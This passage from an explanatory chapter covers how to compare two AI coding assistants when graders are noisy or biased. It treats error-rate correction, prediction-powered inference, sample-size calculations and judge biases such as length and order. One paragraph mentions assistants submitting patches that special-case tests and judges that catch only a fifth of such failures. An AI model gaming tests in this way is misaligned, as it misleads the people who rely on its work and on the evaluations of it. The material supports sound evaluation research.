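| Corrected with one pooled rate (53%) | 27.8% | 72.2% | 44.4 |

With separate rates, the correction gives 50% for both assistants, since (60.5 − 41)/(80 − 41) = 50% and (72.5 − 65)/(80 − 65) = 50%. Using the pooled rate makes the comparison much worse than leaving it uncorrected, because subtracting 53 from both approval rates leaves the 12-point gap unchanged, and dividing by 0.80 − 0.53 = 0.27 then widens it to 44 points. The company therefore has to measure the programmers' errors on each assistant's patches separately.

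Pooling the judge's error rates across models saves labels, but it has produced wrong answers with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those scores with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimate near zero, but the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead.

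The separate correction was so imprecise because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model, with a confidence interval, and weakening the conclusion when the difference is small or varies between models. A shared correction can be wrong even when the judge's values for the two models are similar. On mathematics questions, those values did not differ significantly and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

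A high overall agreement rate can't replace these measurements. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the truth on 90% of responses can still score a model up to 10 points too high or too low, depending on whether its mistakes favor the model. If it overrated one assistant by 10 points and underrated the other by 10, it could hide a true gap of 20 points.

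An evaluator that looks for rare failures, such as patches that special-case a test, may miss most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in automated customer transactions. If such a judge also caught a fifth of individual failures and raised no false alarms, the true number of failures would be about five times the number it reported. If it reported none, multiplying by five would still give zero, and only independent human labels could put a limit on the true rate. So detecting no exploits from either assistant would not show that they exploit tests equally often.

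### Combining a small careful sample with a large cheap one

The company could also use the engineers' verdicts to correct the programmers' average directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this approach *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For each assistant,

estimate = average cheap grade on the large set + average of (careful grade − cheap grade) on the small set

A grade is 1 for an accepted patch and 0 for a rejected one. Suppose the programmers accept 72.5% of the preference-trained assistant's patches in the large set. In the small set of 200, they accept 148 patches (74%), while the engineers accept 102 (51%). The programmers are therefore 23 percentage points too generous on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the assistant's acceptance rate is 72.5 − 23 = 49.5%.

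The same formula works for the gap between the assistants if the single grade on each bug is replaced by the difference between their two grades. The second term then estimates the negative of the differential bias. In the earlier example, a 12-point lead among the programmers and no lead among the engineers would give 12 + (0 − 12) = 0.

The cheap grades may be biased in any way, and nobody needs to know why. But the method does make assumptions:

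- The engineers' grades have to measure the target quality.
- The small set has to be a random sample of the same kind of work as the large one.
- Each assistant needs careful grades of its own patches, unless the company already knows that the cheap grades are equally wrong for both.

An unrepresentative sample can badly skew the estimate. Suppose the engineers reviewed only hard bugs, of which the outcome-trained assistant fixes 25% instead of 50%. The programmers would accept about 51% of those patches, which makes them look 26 points too generous, compared with 10.5 points on the full set. Subtracting 26 points from their acceptance rate on the full set would give an estimate of about 35%, when the true rate is 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it still gives the right answer if the programmers accept the same shares of correct and wrong patches on hard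 bugs as on easy ones. But those shares could differ, since mistakes in hard patches may be more difficult to spot. Drawing the 200 bugs at random avoids the problem.

When the sample is random, prediction-powered inference is more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that its variance is smaller than that of the error-rate correction in large samples. They also study a version with an adjustable weight, λ (lambda):

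estimate = average careful grade + λ × (average cheap grade on the large set − average cheap grade on the small set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the automatic grades. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the automatic grades are biased, so a team can choose the value that makes the estimate least noisy.

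The next table shows the 95% margins of error for the imagined comparison, with 200 careful grades per assistant and unlimited cheap ones.

| Method | Outcome-trained | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' grades alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Error-rate correction | ±15.9 | ±40.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±7.5 | ±8.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±6.4 | ±6.8 |

Even with the best λ, thousands of the programmers' reviews help no more than about 38 extra reviews by engineers of the outcome-trained assistant's patches and 6 of the preference-trained assistant's, so the company would do better to spend the money on more engineers.

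### When cheap grades are worth having

The value of an evaluator's grades depends on how strongly they correlate with careful grades of the same model's work. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for grades of 0 or 1, no unbiased method of combining the two can make a random sample of careful grades worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times its size, where ρ (rho) is that correlation. If an evaluator accepted 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones, and half the patches were correct, the correlation would be 0.8, and 200 careful grades could be worth up to 200/(1 − 0.64), or about 556.

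Model judges often fall short of this when the model they grade is as capable as they are. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the evaluated model's score, adding the judge's grades can at most double the effective number of careful grades. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chat, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest judges graded a much weaker model.

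Suppose a judge grades 100 true-or-false questions using its own answers as the key, and 20 of those answers are wrong. A model that makes only the same 20 mistakes scores 100%, while a better model that makes only 10 of them scores 90%. Without correction, these scores put the worse model first. The judge can't help much with the correction because it is wrong on every question where the better model improved.

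The limit does not apply when judging is easier than doing the task. Running a good set of hidden tests is much easier than fixing a bug, so the tests could save the engineers a lot of work. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the error-rate correction. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong responses, it must judge more than about 85% of them correctly for the correction to beat human grades alone, even in the most favorable case, where half the responses are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met their condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

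Prediction-powered inference can't make up for a very poor judge either. On the biology questions, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, outside that interval. Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when a judge is this weak.

### How many tasks the comparison needs

Both assistants should work on the same bugs, so that those hard for any assistant affect both scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference on each task instead of comparing separate averages. For each bug, the difference is 1 if only the first assistant succeeds, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise.

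Suppose the assistants' results differ on 30% of bugs, and the true gap is 5 points. One assistant then wins on 17.5% of bugs and the other on 12.5%. The variance of the difference is 0.30 − 0.05² = 0.2975. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power), the number of bugs needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2975 / 0.05² ≈ 930

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If the assistants worked on different bugs and fixed 50% and 55% of them, the company would need about 1,560 bugs per assistant. Detecting a 2-point gap would require about 5,900 paired bugs, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

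This calculation assumes perfect grades. An evaluator that accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones from either assistant shrinks a 5-point gap to 3.5 points. If its verdicts on the two assistants still differ on 30% of bugs, the company needs about 1,900 bugs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for planning the sample size of a study that combines careful and cheap grades.

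Bugs from the same project also tend to be similarly difficult, so 930 bugs from ten projects provide less information than 930 from hundreds. Miller shows how to adjust for such groups. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the adjustment tripled the standard error. Having each assistant attempt every bug several times reduces the noise from luck, but the comparison still needs a broad selection of bugs.

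Using more bugs would reduce noise but not bias, as in the earlier example of a false 8-point lead, so the programmers' false 12-point lead would only look more certain.

The calculation also covers only these two assistants. If the company wants to know which kind of training is better in general, it has to train several models of each kind with different random seeds, because a single run may turn out unusually well or badly.

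### When evaluators disagree

Suppose the company adds two more evaluators, a new set of hidden tests and a Claude judge. The tests put the outcome-trained assistant 6 points ahead, and the judge puts the preference-trained assistant 9 points ahead. As with a panel, the company should report both results instead of only their average, and then look for a bias that could explain the disagreement.

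The tests may require error messages in a form that only the outcome-trained assistant has learned. The engineers can check this by examining failed patches from both assistants. The judge may favor the preference-trained assistant's patches because of their detailed comments. The engineers can check this by deleting the comments and having the judge compare the patches again. If the preference-trained assistant's lead falls from 9 points to 2, the comments explain most of that lead.

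Knowing a judge's biases beforehand helps, because otherwise a team can invent one to explain away any result it dislikes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases in several models and found that they vary a great deal. OpenAI's o4-mini had a bias rate of 30.5 for length and 9.1 for the order of responses, while Kimi-K2 had 13.0 for length and 25.4 for order. If o4-mini preferred an assistant that writes longer answers and Kimi-K2 did not, the team could reasonably suspect length bias.

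However, correcting for such a tendency can also remove real quality, as with length control on the chat benchmarks. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected for length when picking the best summaries of news articles. People also gave longer summaries higher scores in that dataset, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries recovered from 0.52 to 0.43. The method helped on another dataset where length was unrelated to quality. Similarly, the company can discount comments when judging whether a patch fixes a bug, because comments don't affect that, but it couldn't if the target were code that developers would want to maintain.

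A verdict against an evaluator's known lean deserves extra weight. Suppose a judge that leans toward the preference-trained assistant picks it 90% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is worse. If the company starts with no opinion, a verdict for the preference-trained assistant raises the probability that it is better only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. A verdict for the outcome-trained assistant raises that assistant's probability to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. The near-tie in mathematics that Yin and colleagues found is also persuasive because their answer check should have favored the outcome-trained model.

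Evaluators may also disagree because they measure different things, as hidden tests and maintainers do. In that case, neither verdict needs correcting, and the target chosen at the start determines which one to use.

If the split remains unexplained, the company should rely on the engineers, whose verdict it chose as final before seeing any results. With 200 paired bugs, and the two assistants getting different results on 30% of them, the margin of error on the engineers' estimate of the gap is about 7.6 points. If the gap they find is smaller than that, the company will have to review more bugs or accept that it can't yet tell which assistant is better.
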